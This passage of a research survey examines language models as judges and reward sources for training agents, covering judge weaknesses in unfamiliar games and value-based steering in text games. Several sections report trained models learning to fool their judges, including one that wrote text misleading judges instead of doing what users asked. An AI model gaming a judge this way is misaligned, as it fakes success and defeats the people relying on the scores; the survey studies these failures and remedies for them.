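With A = 0.2, F = 0.9 and M = 0.04, the gap is about 0.71. It cannot exceed 1 − A, so it must be small when the model is usually right. Zhou found a gap of only 9 percentage points when the model reasoned before answering and got about 84 per cent right. Like the oracle case, this suggests that the danger is greatest on tasks that an agent can rarely solve honestly.

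Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against judges of different sizes, in twelve combinations. No combination raised accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points on average, although the judges accepted more answers in all eleven combinations where Wang recorded acceptance. The table shows the smaller model, with half a billion parameters, before and after 150 training steps.

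| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

With correct answers as the reward, this model's accuracy stayed at about 32 per cent, so the judges did not cause its failure to improve, though the weaker ones probably caused the collapse. The larger of the two models improved by 5.4 points with correct answers as the reward, so the judges had limited its improvement. The wrong answers that the judges accepted could look ordinary. In one, every step was right except the last addition.

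Judges that were better at telling right from wrong before training tended to be fooled less, and within a model family the larger judge did better. A better judge is therefore worth having, but a small test can overstate a judge's quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt the researchers adjusted until it matched people's labels 80 per cent of the time on part of a test set. On the full set, it matched them only 51.9 per cent of the time.

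### Reasoning, juries and other remedies

A judge that reasons before it answers is harder to fool, but training a model against it can produce more skilful deception. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. On ordinary answers, a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason agreed with the stronger judge slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter judge that did (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). But models trained on judges that did not reason, whatever their size, eventually earned nearly full marks from those judges while their marks from the stronger one fell. Models trained on the reasoning judges earned rising marks from both those judges and the stronger one.

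When Liu and colleagues read the output of one of these successful models, they found that it no longer did what users asked. In all 100 examples they inspected, it wrote text that misled judges into approving of its replies. This also misled GPT-4.1 in a separate test of creative writing, where the model beat the comparison system about 90 per cent of the time. A second, stronger judge is therefore not enough to establish that a trained model has improved, and somebody has to read its output. The reasoning judges also needed 32 GPUs in addition to the 32 that trained the model, for up to 120 hours.

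Another common suggestion is to use several judges. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes voting among reward models as a response to the unreliability of any single one. But Zhou found that three judges from different companies, all of which had to agree, still accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers from a model trained to score well with one judge. Training directly on the unanimous verdict raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41 to 73 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that averaging four judges made the reward smoother, but with long training the reward still rose while accuracy fell. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that combining reward models often increases the resources needed to train or use them.

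The most effective remedy in these experiments was to make the judge write down its own answer before assessing the one it was given. Zhou's judge accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers when instructed only to recompute the answer, and 1.2 per cent when it had to write its answer down first. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer and accepted only a match. When this version was used as the reward during training, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

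Having the judge write its own solution first requires a judge that can solve the task, which gives up much of the advantage of judging over acting. On the programming problems, this helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion worse, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that can be compared exactly, and a description such as "The door opens." has no correct answer to match. The nearest equivalent in a game may be to have the judge list worthwhile events before it sees what the agent did, as ELLM does with its suggested goals, but Zhou's results don't show whether this would make the judge harder to exploit.

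Designers can also restrain the agent. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested two penalties for this, using a small judge that was given the correct answers. The first penalises a model for moving far from its original behaviour. The second penalises large gradients, which steers training away from solutions where a slight change in the model greatly changes the reward. Without either penalty, the model soon learned to raise its scores with meaningless formatting. Both prevented the worst of this, and the second gave better final accuracy. Liu and colleagues, however, found that the first penalty did not stop models from exploiting their judges. It also discourages useful changes in behaviour along with harmful ones.

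ONI collects fresh labels while the agent plays, which requires running the language model throughout training. These labels can correct a reward model that scores unfamiliar messages wrongly, but not the judge's own errors. In the experiments by Zhou, Wang, and Liu and colleagues, the judges assessed new answers throughout training, and the models still learned to fool them. Correcting the judge's errors takes information from outside the judge, such as the result of running a program or a person's verdict on what the agent actually did.

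## Where the judgement fails in unfamiliar environments

An agent that trains on a judge's scores will find situations that the judge gets wrong. In an unfamiliar environment, the judge may also be wrong about ordinary situations that no agent has sought out. The caption may omit the fact that matters, or the model may not recognise what it is shown. The description may also use familiar words for things that behave in unfamiliar ways, so that common sense leads to the wrong judgement.

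### What the caption leaves out

Suppose that a NetHack player sees the message "There is a staircase down here." For a healthy character, going deeper is progress, worth +1. For a character close to death it is probably fatal, worth −10. If 20 per cent of the characters who reach a staircase are dying, its average worth is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2

A judge that sees only the text will call the staircase good every time. It will be right in four cases out of five, but an agent that always followed its advice would do worse than one that ignored staircases. The advice does more harm than good once more than one character in eleven is dying. Even a judge with perfect knowledge of NetHack could do little better from the same text. It could rate staircases lower because some characters are dying, but it would then misjudge them for every healthy character.

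Both the judge and the separate reward model that learns from its answers need the character's health as an input. Suppose that the judge is given the character's health, compares the staircase with some neutral event, and chooses correctly every time. It prefers the staircase in 80 per cent of the pairs and the neutral event in the other 20 per cent. If the reward model is still given only the message, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the staircase's score ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, above the neutral event's. The staircase still scores higher because comparisons record how often one situation is better than another, not by how much.

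Motif had both limitations, because Klissarov and colleagues gave the judge and the reward model only the message. The agent itself did receive the character's health, which makes the problem less serious. Death ends the game and any further reward, so an agent can learn from experience to avoid stairs when it is weak, even if the message always earns the same reward. This correction isn't available when a judge's score directly decides a single action.

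### What it costs to show more

Adding facts to a caption multiplies the number of possible captions. If the description includes ten levels of health, five of hunger and four of nearby danger, a single message can appear in 200 different captions. The judge has to compare many more situations, and the reward model has to learn which added facts matter for which messages.

Longer captions can also disable the count that stops Motif's agents from repeating themselves. If the caption includes the character's health, the same staircase counts as two different events when the character has 14 health points and when it has 13, and the agent can collect the full reward twice. To prevent this, a designer would have to score the full caption but count only repeats of the message.

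Methods that measure similarity also have a problem with long descriptions. Shen and colleagues found that when a program turns a whole scene into one list of numbers, the rest of the scene can obscure an important change. Even a short phrase such as "blue mug on the table" mixes the mug's colour with its location, so the colour makes it harder to detect that the mug has moved. Their system avoids this by separating the attributes, but it has to run a language model on every observation.

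An image includes many details that a caption omits, but the judge has to recognise them. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several models that accept images on 100 pairs of pictures per task, asking which picture was closer to the goal. Guessing would be right half the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right more than 70 per cent of the time on every task. Among the small open models, Phi-3.5-Vision reached 90 per cent on milking a cow and shearing a sheep in a Minecraft environment, and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny reached 85 per cent on fighting a spider, but neither was reliable across all tasks. With 100 pairs, a score of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 points, so small differences between the models mean little. The variation between tasks is large enough that a designer has to test a judge on the task at hand.

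A judge that usually recognises progress may still be poor at recognising success. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an image-based judge assessed whether a simulated robot had completed a task called Assemble-Nut, and it often reported success too early. Its reward rose steadily during training, but the robot never completed the task. The paper proposes using demonstrations to improve the judge's prompt, which requires somebody to know what success looks like and to record it.

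### A judge that does not understand the scene

The sweeping task in MetaWorld, where agents trained on PaliGemma's preferences succeeded only 15 per cent of the time, is the clearest case of a judge that lacked the knowledge it needed. Klissarov and colleagues diagnosed the problem by measuring how well the model predicted captions of the scene. They used a standard measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

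where n is the number of words, or pieces of words, in the caption, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th one after seeing those before it. A model that always hesitated between 16 equally likely words would have a perplexity of 16. PaliGemma's was 16.03.

Training PaliGemma on about 100 images captioned by GPT-4o greatly improved the agents' success and only slightly weakened the model's general abilities, though its score on one general test, which uses diagrams, went up.

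For comparison, the researchers trained the same model to act. They replaced its least-used words with codes for the robot's movements and had it imitate an expert. Whenever the model improved significantly on the task, it lost all its earlier knowledge, probably because movement codes, unlike captions, do not resemble what it had learned before. The researchers add that training the model to act can be more effective for someone who cares only about the task. But a designer who wants to use the judge in other environments has good reason to prefer captions.

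One hundred captions take little work to produce, but here they came from a stronger model that could already interpret the scene. In an environment that no model can interpret, a person would have to write them. The result also concerns recognising events more than learning new rules. Sweeping an object into a hole is a familiar idea, and PaliGemma mainly had to learn what it looks like.

A small reward model trained for one environment is much less accurate in another. Shen and colleagues generated about 350,000 runs to train reward models for their five text environments. A reward model trained on online shopping had an error of 0.242 on shopping, but 0.707 on both household chores and text adventures, which is no better than scores unrelated to the truth. Across all models trained on a single environment, the error was on average 138 per cent higher in new environments.

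A general language model prompted to output a number did much better without such training. This suggests that asking a large model again in each new environment works better than reusing a small network trained on its answers elsewhere. However, the environments are public and several years old, so the language model, unlike the reward models, may have seen them before.

### When familiar things behave differently

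Klissarov and colleagues also tested a judge on Eldrow, their altered version of Wordle in which the colours have new meanings. In Wordle, the colour of each letter shows whether it belongs in the hidden word. The judge's scores correlated almost perfectly with the value of each situation in Wordle, but very poorly in Eldrow. The correlation recovered when the researchers added hints about the new rules to the prompt.

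The judge's recovery matters as much as its failure. A person who had not heard about the new colours would also misjudge the game, so the failure shows only that the judge lacked information. A judge that had read the new rules and still followed the old ones would be more worrying.

Older models often kept to a symbol's usual meaning after being told to redefine it. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) collected tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. In one task, models had to redefine π as 462 and then give its first digit. The smallest models in each family chose "4" over "3" more often than chance. In more than half of the families, the largest model scored at or below chance. These included Chinchilla and PaLM, the two largest models overall. The person who submitted the task had expected this because they thought larger models would be more confident in the usual meaning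 and less able to set it aside.

Newer models follow such instructions better. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) told a model that "letter" means "mouse" and asked it to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and grey. The probability of the completion that fitted the new meaning rose from 0 to 59 per cent, while the probability of the original completion fell from 18 to 2 per cent. The model only had to apply one new definition in one sentence, which is much easier than keeping track of changed rules through a whole game.

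Planning puzzles are a harder test. Researchers take a puzzle with fully stated rules and change the names in it, so that the logic stays the same but the words no longer help. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists twenty such disguises for a puzzle about stacking blocks. One calls the four moves "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast", and calls one of the conditions "pain". Others use nonsense words such as "tltezi". Researchers made these disguises to test planners, but the first could also mislead a model judging desirability, since "pain" is neither good nor bad in a puzzle about blocks.

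*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) compared models on ordinary and disguised versions of the same planning tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the ordinary tasks and none of the disguised ones, while GPT-5 solved 205 ordinary tasks and 152 disguised ones. The paper attributes the improvement mainly to training for problems that require reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did only modestly worse on the disguised tasks, though it needed far more reasoning for them and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. In its written reasoning, it recognised four of the puzzles despite their disguises, so some of its success may have come from memory.

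Reasoning models can usually apply stated rules that contradict the ordinary meaning of the words. Doing so takes more reasoning, which a designer who wants millions of quick judgements has a reason to limit. Reasoning models might also do better on the reworded moral scenarios of Schröder and colleagues.

### The key that fits but does not open

The judgement is harder when nobody states the rules. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with a red door and three keys, familiar objects that common sense handles well. The red key matches the door but never opens it. Only the blue key works for the first twenty rounds, and then, without warning, only the green one does. Two versions add further surprises. In one, the agent can lift the box it has come for only if the door is shut and its hands are empty. In the other, using the key only unlocks the door, and the agent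 has to put the key down and try the door again to open it.

The researchers compared two agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. One relied on the model's assumptions about how things work. The other, EvoBelief, could also run experiments, write down rules and use them once they had passed several tests.

| Version of the game | Success with the model's assumptions, before → after the switch | Success with tested rules, before → after the switch |
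|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only with door shut and hands empty | 0% → 0% | 62% → 95% |
| Door needs a second, empty-handed try | 2% → 0% | 78% → 82% |
| Milder control version | 48% → 50% | 83% → 78% |

EvoBelief succeeded in 69.6 per cent of rounds on new layouts not used to develop it, while the other agent succeeded in 1.3 per cent. Swapping all the colour and room names did not reduce EvoBelief's success, which suggests that its rules came from what it had observed. When the researchers removed either the experiments or the rules, success fell back to the level achieved by relying on the model's assumptions.

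The model was acting here, not judging, but a judge would make the same assumptions. Next to a red door, almost any judge, and almost any person, would prefer picking up the red key to picking up the blue one. An agent trained on this preference would be rewarded for picking up the red key, which is a decoy. The damage would be small if the agent were also rewarded for opening the door, since it would soon find that the red key does not work. The damage would be larger if the agent kept returning to the red key in every new round because of the preference.

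People can make the same mistake, as the disguised dangers in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues showed. Masking some kinds of prior knowledge increased the time people needed from about 2 minutes to more than 20. The most important kinds were very general, such as the expectations that a scene contains distinct objects that matter and that things that look alike behave alike. The decoy key violates only a specific expectation about colours, whereas a judge without the general expectations would be of little use.

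### Learning the rules of new games

Newer models are much better at finding out how an unfamiliar game works. The best-known measure is ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. The foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* reports that this model had reached 30.16 per cent by July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from the foundation, reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September on the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, but the 62.7 per cent score is the one to compare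 with earlier models.

This is very fast progress, and it rules out the claim that language models are helpless without familiar rules. But ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a player acts and infers goals when it can try things, see what happens and adjust. A judge like Motif's chooses between two captions and never learns whether it was right. A model that works out the aim of a game has presumably also learned to recognise progress towards it, so it could probably become a good judge of that game, but only after playing it or reading a record of somebody else's play.

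*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models gain from such experience. The researchers wrote 20 text games with hidden rules that are new or go against expectations. In one, hard work does nothing for the player's career, while stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. Agents played most games five times and the hardest ten times, and the researchers converted the scores to a common scale.

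Claude Opus 5 needed experience from earlier rounds to improve. When it started each round with no record of earlier ones, it averaged 36.6, and its scores fell slightly from the first rounds to the last. When it could read the complete record, it averaged 48.2 and improved by 11.4 points. In Claude Code, Anthropic's software for the model, it averaged 62.3 and improved by 27.1 points. A judge that considers each pair of captions afresh also has no record of earlier cases to learn from.

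The researchers also recruited between 21 and 30 students for each game. The best student's highest score averaged 84.3 across the games, slightly above the 81.8 of Opus 5 in Claude Code. This comparison favours people, because it uses only the best of more than twenty players for each game. The same students' average over all their rounds was 53.5, below the model's. Judging by the records of play, people seem to have tried more varied strategies, while agents more often repeated one that had worked.

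The stolen lunch also shows why a judge needs to be told which kind of desirability to rate. The theft is morally unacceptable but counts as progress towards promotion, so a judge that condemns it is right only about its morality. A judge that has learned the game's rules well enough to approve of the theft should approve of it only as progress towards promotion.

Models still have difficulty with altered laws of nature. In *SciGame* (2026), they try to discover either real scientific laws or invented variants. With four observations, they worked out many of the real laws but not the invented ones. On one set of invented laws that involve time, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose only from 9.7 to 16.7 per cent when it could gather observations as it went, and GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 8.3 to 1.4 per cent. The paper suggests that familiar laws may keep models from accepting unfamiliar ones. A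 simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that someone who already knows a real law needs only a few observations to confirm it, but must work out an invented law from the observations alone, and four may be too few for anybody.

### Whether a judge notices that it is out of its depth

A judge that lacks the relevant knowledge would do less harm if it reported its uncertainty. Motif's judge could answer "None" when it was uncertain, but in the later comparison of methods, the same answer means that the two situations are equally good. Training treats both meanings alike, so when the judge can't interpret either message, the reward model learns that they are worth the same, even though the judge never rated them as equal. It would be safer to give the judge separate answers for "equal" and "don't know" and to drop the "don't know" answers from the training data.

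That helps only if the judge can tell when it doesn't know, and the Eldrow experiment is discouraging. The language model's perplexity was 5.06 on a description of Wordle's rules and 6.97 on a description of Eldrow's. Klissarov and colleagues note that this difference is modest, yet the judge's scores went from nearly perfect to almost useless. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model, and a single surprising word can reverse the meaning of every colour in the game. The method also requires a written description of the new rules, and anyone who has one can put it in the prompt. PaliGemma's high perplexity on the sweeping task was a more useful warning, because the captions described ordinary scenes that the model should have found easy to predict.

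Asking the same question many times would not reveal the problem either. Repeated questioning worked for the factual questions of Yue and Vance because their models gave varying answers when they lacked the knowledge. A model that has no information about the decoy would choose the red key nearly every time, so it would appear confident.

Models may be better at recognising that a situation is new than at recognising that they have misjudged it. Klissarov and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro 500 frames of an agent exploring one room of a maze, then single frames from another run, and asked which showed something new. The model correctly picked out the frames from a room it had not seen. But this was one maze and one model, and the model was given all the frames it had to compare. A model judging a new game would have to compare the scene with its training data, which it cannot look up. Even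 if it could, it would not flag the decoy key as new, because a red key beside a red door looks familiar.

Experience can also make a model overconfident. In one of the games by Li and colleagues, players combine ingredients to make gems. After a single combination failed, one agent built on Opus 5 wrote itself a rule against trying many others, including one that would have worked. Another concluded after several failures that better gems were impossible and kept repeating the recipes it knew. Agents built on the model Kimi K3 did best when they kept the full record of play instead of a summary, because they could go back to the evidence when a conclusion proved wrong.

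Wang and colleagues' system tests the model's beliefs instead of relying on the model's own sense of what it knows. It writes each belief as a claim that evidence could disprove, such as "if the agent holds the blue key, using it on the door unlocks the door". The event that suggested a claim isn't sufficient evidence for it, so the claim can influence decisions only after it has held up in enough separate rounds, with enough different objects and in enough independent tests. Ambiguous tests count neither for nor against it. When a counterexample appears, the system narrows the claim to the cases that still support it, or stops using it. This is how the agent recovered after the switch from the blue key to the green one.

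A judge could use the same records and withhold its opinion of a key until some agent had tried it. But experiments use up the agent's steps, and some would be unacceptable in a hospital or on a road. The method also suits only claims that an observation can refute. An agent that tries every key can learn which one opens the door, but not whether the people on the other side want it opened.

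## Whether the judgement can stand in for human values

An agent could find out whether the people behind a door want it opened by watching what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer the reward a person seems to pursue from the person's behaviour. All of these methods need an assumption about how well people pursue what they want, and some researchers hope language models can supply it.

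### Why behaviour alone does not reveal what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, described a person by two things. A reward function R states what the person wants, and a planner p turns those wants into behaviour, with all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy π:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Suppose a woman finds a key, carries it to a locked door and opens the door. At least four explanations fit her behaviour.

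| What she wants | How she chooses her actions |
|---|---|
| To get into the next room | She does what will get her there |
| To stay out of the next room | She always does what serves her goal worst |
| To perform each of these actions for its own sake | She does whatever is most rewarding at that moment |
| Nothing | She would do the same whatever she wanted |

Watching her for longer does not help. Even an observer who could predict what she would do in every situation could not use those predictions to choose between the four explanations, because all four predict the same behaviour.

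Choosing the simplest explanation favours explanations that nobody believes, and it can't separate a person's goal from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The last two add only a few lines to that description, so they are about as short as possible. A realistic version of the first is longer, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes. The second is the first with two minus signs added, so the two are about equally long.

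This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. But the main point is that some assumption about how people plan or what they want has to come from outside the observations, and that holds without this part. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". They note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

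### Letting a language model supply the assumptions

The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that this mattered in practice. His example was Garry Kasparov, who won a game of chess against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. It would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov was trying to lose and failed. Armstrong replied in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* that he himself had tried to lose to his young daughter and failed, because he couldn't get her to see the trick available to her. The context makes the supposition ridiculous in Kasparov's case, and an observer has to know what the context means.

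Language models have learned from text full of such knowledge. Armstrong told GPT-3 that Kasparov had made a slightly inferior queen move, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did when the opponent was Deep Blue and the prize was $700,000. For the same move against his young daughter, "who he was trying to encourage to play chess", it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoyment. In terms of the table, the model picks the explanation that people would pick.

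The second prompt almost reveals the answer, because it includes what Kasparov was trying to do. Armstrong tried a few other cases, all of them obvious to a person, and claimed only that the model had some judgement and that later models would have more. This claim is easy to accept, since recent models rank everyday scenarios much as people do.

Whittingham went further in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback on Alignment with Human Values* and proposed using the judgement as a reward. Nobody can write a complete account of human values into a reward function, so we can at best hope for a good approximation, and feedback from language models that also accept images may be the best candidate. Whittingham gives four reasons. First, the models have learned a great deal about human values, and this knowledge is easy to draw out. Second, developers have had broad success in tuning them with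 fairly small sets of human feedback, and a supervising model may not need to behave perfectly if it is helpful and has learned what people value. Third, models that accept images can supervise many kinds of task. Fourth, they are cheap enough to use at the scale training requires.

The accompanying experiment took four weeks and had a budget of about $100. A robot in a simulated home had to reach a piece of fruit, with a cat somewhere between them. Moving over the cat killed it and left a bloodstain. Whittingham first trained the robot only to reach the fruit quickly, then gave GPT-4o-mini the pictures from 10,000 attempts and asked whether the robot's actions aligned with human values, without telling it that the cat mattered. A small network learned to predict these answers, and in further training the robot received no reward for an attempt that the network predicted GPT-4o-mini would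 judge misaligned.

| | Before feedback | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat survives | 37.6% | 93.6% | 96.9% |
| Robot reaches the fruit | 99.0% | 89.9% | 94.1% |
| Average number of steps | 11.5 | 20.7 | 17.2 |

GPT-4o-mini approved of 188 of the 6,240 attempts in which the cat died and disapproved of 12 of the 3,760 in which it lived, so its verdict matched the cat's fate 98 per cent of the time. The small network matched GPT-4o-mini's verdicts 97.6 per cent of the time. It had probably learned little more than whether the robot had touched the cat, as Whittingham also suspected, and one line of code could have checked that. The experiment does show that nobody had to think of writing that line, which would be an advantage in a home with hundreds of things worth protecting. An experiment with one cat can't show whether the method would find them all.

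*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) assesses an older argument about human values. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of very capable AI, had long argued that it would be hard to specify what people value. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave the example in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* of somebody who wants to rescue their mother from a building and wishes for her to be further from its centre. Throwing her out of the building would satisfy the wish. So many things matter to us about a rescue that any short description leaves some of them out.

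Barnett argued that GPT-4 can already tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person, at least when it reads about them. It also gives its answer openly, so a designer can use it as a function that takes an outcome and returns its value. If MIRI's researchers thought such a function would be hard to obtain, they should now think this part of the problem is easier. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that getting an AI to care about them would be easy.

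### Steering players in text games

Text games offer a harder test than the robot and the cat, because they contain many kinds of harm. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, labelled the actions in 25 adventure games from the 1980s. Students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of code. They marked whether an action was good or bad, whether it affected the player or others, and how serious it was on a scale from 1 to 3, with murder at 3 and theft at 2. The labels ignore the circumstances, so murder counts as bad even if the story might justify it. By these labels, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points in expert play were immoral.

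The judge was RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that the researchers trained on the part of ETHICS about everyday right and wrong. It received each action the player was considering as a short sentence, such as "I take the lamp." (an invented example), and scored how immoral the action was. The player's network estimated Q(c, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation c. If the judge's score exceeded a threshold, the researchers subtracted 10 from this estimate, which in practice ruled the action out.

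| Player | Immorality per game | Share of remaining points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent without a judge | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| The same agent with the judge | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| The same agent with the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The judge reduced immorality by 39 per cent on these averages, although the paper's text gives 64 per cent. The agents lost almost no points, but they had few to lose, since they earned under 4 per cent of those available from where they started. The expert's record suggests that a player who finished the games would face harder choices. The gap between the judge and the true labels also leaves a lot of room for a better judge. This one was given only the action, so its judgement of a player taking a lamp could not depend on who owned the lamp.

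Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a judge trained on the pleasantness part of ETHICS. It allowed more immoral actions overall (2.44) but fewer of the most serious kind, whose score fell from 0.054 to 0.040. A judge of pleasantness can therefore also restrain an agent from immoral actions, though from different ones.

*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) checked the students' labels by showing 210 labelled situations to crowdworkers, with the 15 preceding turns of play for context. The workers considered 81 per cent of the situations morally significant. They agreed with the students on whether a situation was good or bad 67 per cent of the time, but matched the complete label, including seriousness, only 24 per cent of the time. Two workers agreed with each other on good or bad 83 per cent of the time, but their agreement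 was only 0.30 on a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A judge that reproduced the students' labels perfectly would therefore still often disagree with an ordinary reader of the same scene.

Their own agent relied on Delphi, the model trained on a large collection of people's moral judgements. Instead of vetoing actions during play, they used Delphi to train the small language model that suggested actions. Each example action a in context c counted for less if Delphi thought it bad:

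loss = λ × (1 − P(bad | c, a)) × (the usual loss for predicting the action)

Here λ is a constant. If Delphi gives "bad" a probability of 0.9, the example has a tenth of its normal weight, and the model seldom learns to suggest such actions. This agent did about 25 per cent less harm than the best earlier agents for each percentage point of the game it completed, and it completed slightly more (3.76 against 3.62 per cent). When the researchers reversed the weights to favour bad actions, the agent did more harm and earned fewer points, so good behaviour and success evidently don't always conflict in these games.

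They conflict more in MACHIAVELLI (Pan and colleagues, 2023), a set of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. Labels record whether each choice a player can make involves deception, killing, stealing or other violations, whether it reduces other characters' well-being, and how much power it gives the player. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to recognise each kind of harm. The models matched the labels 88.8 per cent of the time on average and found 89.6 per cent of the harmful choices. As in ETHICS, the training examples were the clearer ones, because the researchers discarded those on which the human labellers had no consensus.

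Any one kind of harm is rare, so even a good judge can raise more false alarms than correct ones. The collection contains nearly 100 choices that involve killing and close to 20,000 that don't. A judge that caught 90 of 100 killings but wrongly flagged 10 per cent of 20,000 other choices would raise 2,000 false alarms, more than twenty for every killing it caught.

Mujtaba and colleagues took agents that had already learned to maximise points and mixed their preferences with the judge's:

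P(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_judge(a)

The agent plays as before when α is 0, and the judge makes every choice when α is 1. The comparison is with an earlier method by Pan and colleagues, in which a judge penalises harmful actions during training. The table gives averages for ten games, with points as a percentage of those available.

| Player | Points | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
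| Trained only for points | 29.7 | 162 |
| Penalised by a judge during training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Steered after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Steered after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Steered by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 |
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |

Each steered agent avoided only one kind of harm, and the table averages over all of them, so steering reduces the targeted harm more than the table shows. Steered agents with α at 1 killed about half as often as under random play, while agents penalised during training killed slightly more often than under random play. But steering also lost far more points. Penalising agents during training removed most of the excess violations and reduced points by about 7 per cent, whereas steering them afterwards with α at 0.5 led to slightly fewer violations in total but reduced points by nearly half. The advantage of steering is that it doesn't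 require retraining the agent.

Steering agents away from killing and other physical harm also tended to increase deception and spying. The games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a serious one, so an agent that avoids the serious wrong may choose the milder one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the two wrongs compare, and a judge that assesses only a single harm does not make that comparison.

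### Ten vases and a person

*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) argues that grid worlds support only narrow ethical questions, so it recommends text games. But errors are easier to trace in a simple world. In *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, Wang (2024) used three grid worlds to study side effects (harm an agent does on the way to its goal) and unsafe exploration (harm it does while learning). In each, the agent had to fetch a key and reach an exit.

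GPT-3.5 rated the consequence of touching each object from −10 to 10, and the agent received the rating as a reward. Before moving, the agent also checked the ratings of neighbouring objects, and if one had a negative rating n, it avoided that square with probability |n|/10. Breaking a vase had a rating of −3, so the agent avoided the vase 30 per cent of the time even before training. After training, it never broke the vase that stood on the shortest path, while an agent without the ratings broke it in 215 of 300 test runs.

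In the second world, the agent had to break ten vases on one path to the exit or kill a person on the other. Killing a person was rated −10, the lowest possible rating, and breaking a vase was rated −3. Ten vases added up to −30, so the agent learned to kill the person. The individual ratings are sensible, but adding them makes four broken vases worse than a death. A wider scale would only raise the number of vases needed to outweigh a death.

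Wang corrected this by having GPT-3.5 compare complete paths, each described as a list of events. GPT-3.5 refused to make the comparison unless the prompt called it hypothetical. It then preferred the broken vases, and training slightly raised the value of every step on the preferred path. The agent gradually stopped killing the person. This is a better argument for comparisons than most, because the rating scale could not express the difference that mattered. It also shows that a model's judgements can reflect the right values and still produce the wrong reward.

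The third world tested social norms. The agent avoided showering and changing clothes when the prompt placed it in public, but still ate a hamburger. In private it did all three. Fifteen people rated the same events, and their average ratings were close to GPT-3.5's except for eating in public. Individual ratings for that event varied widely, apparently because some people imagined a restaurant and others a bus.

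### Objections that better models may partly answer

One of the two conditions Armstrong attached to his argument is that a language model's words refer to the right things, because the model connects descriptions of behaviour with descriptions of goals. A system could write perceptively about human flourishing and still mean something different from us by "human" and "flourishing". A reader replied below the essay that a model that learns enough text also learns what the words refer to, because text reflects the world it describes. For example, "dogs are mammals" is a more common sentence than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals.

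For ordinary uses of words, this reply seems right, and the remaining errors are mostly in recognising what happened. When GPT-4o-mini approved of a robot that had killed the cat, it had often misidentified the bloodstain as a spill that the robot was cleaning up, so its approval presumably didn't reflect a judgement that killing cats was acceptable. Better models should make fewer such mistakes.

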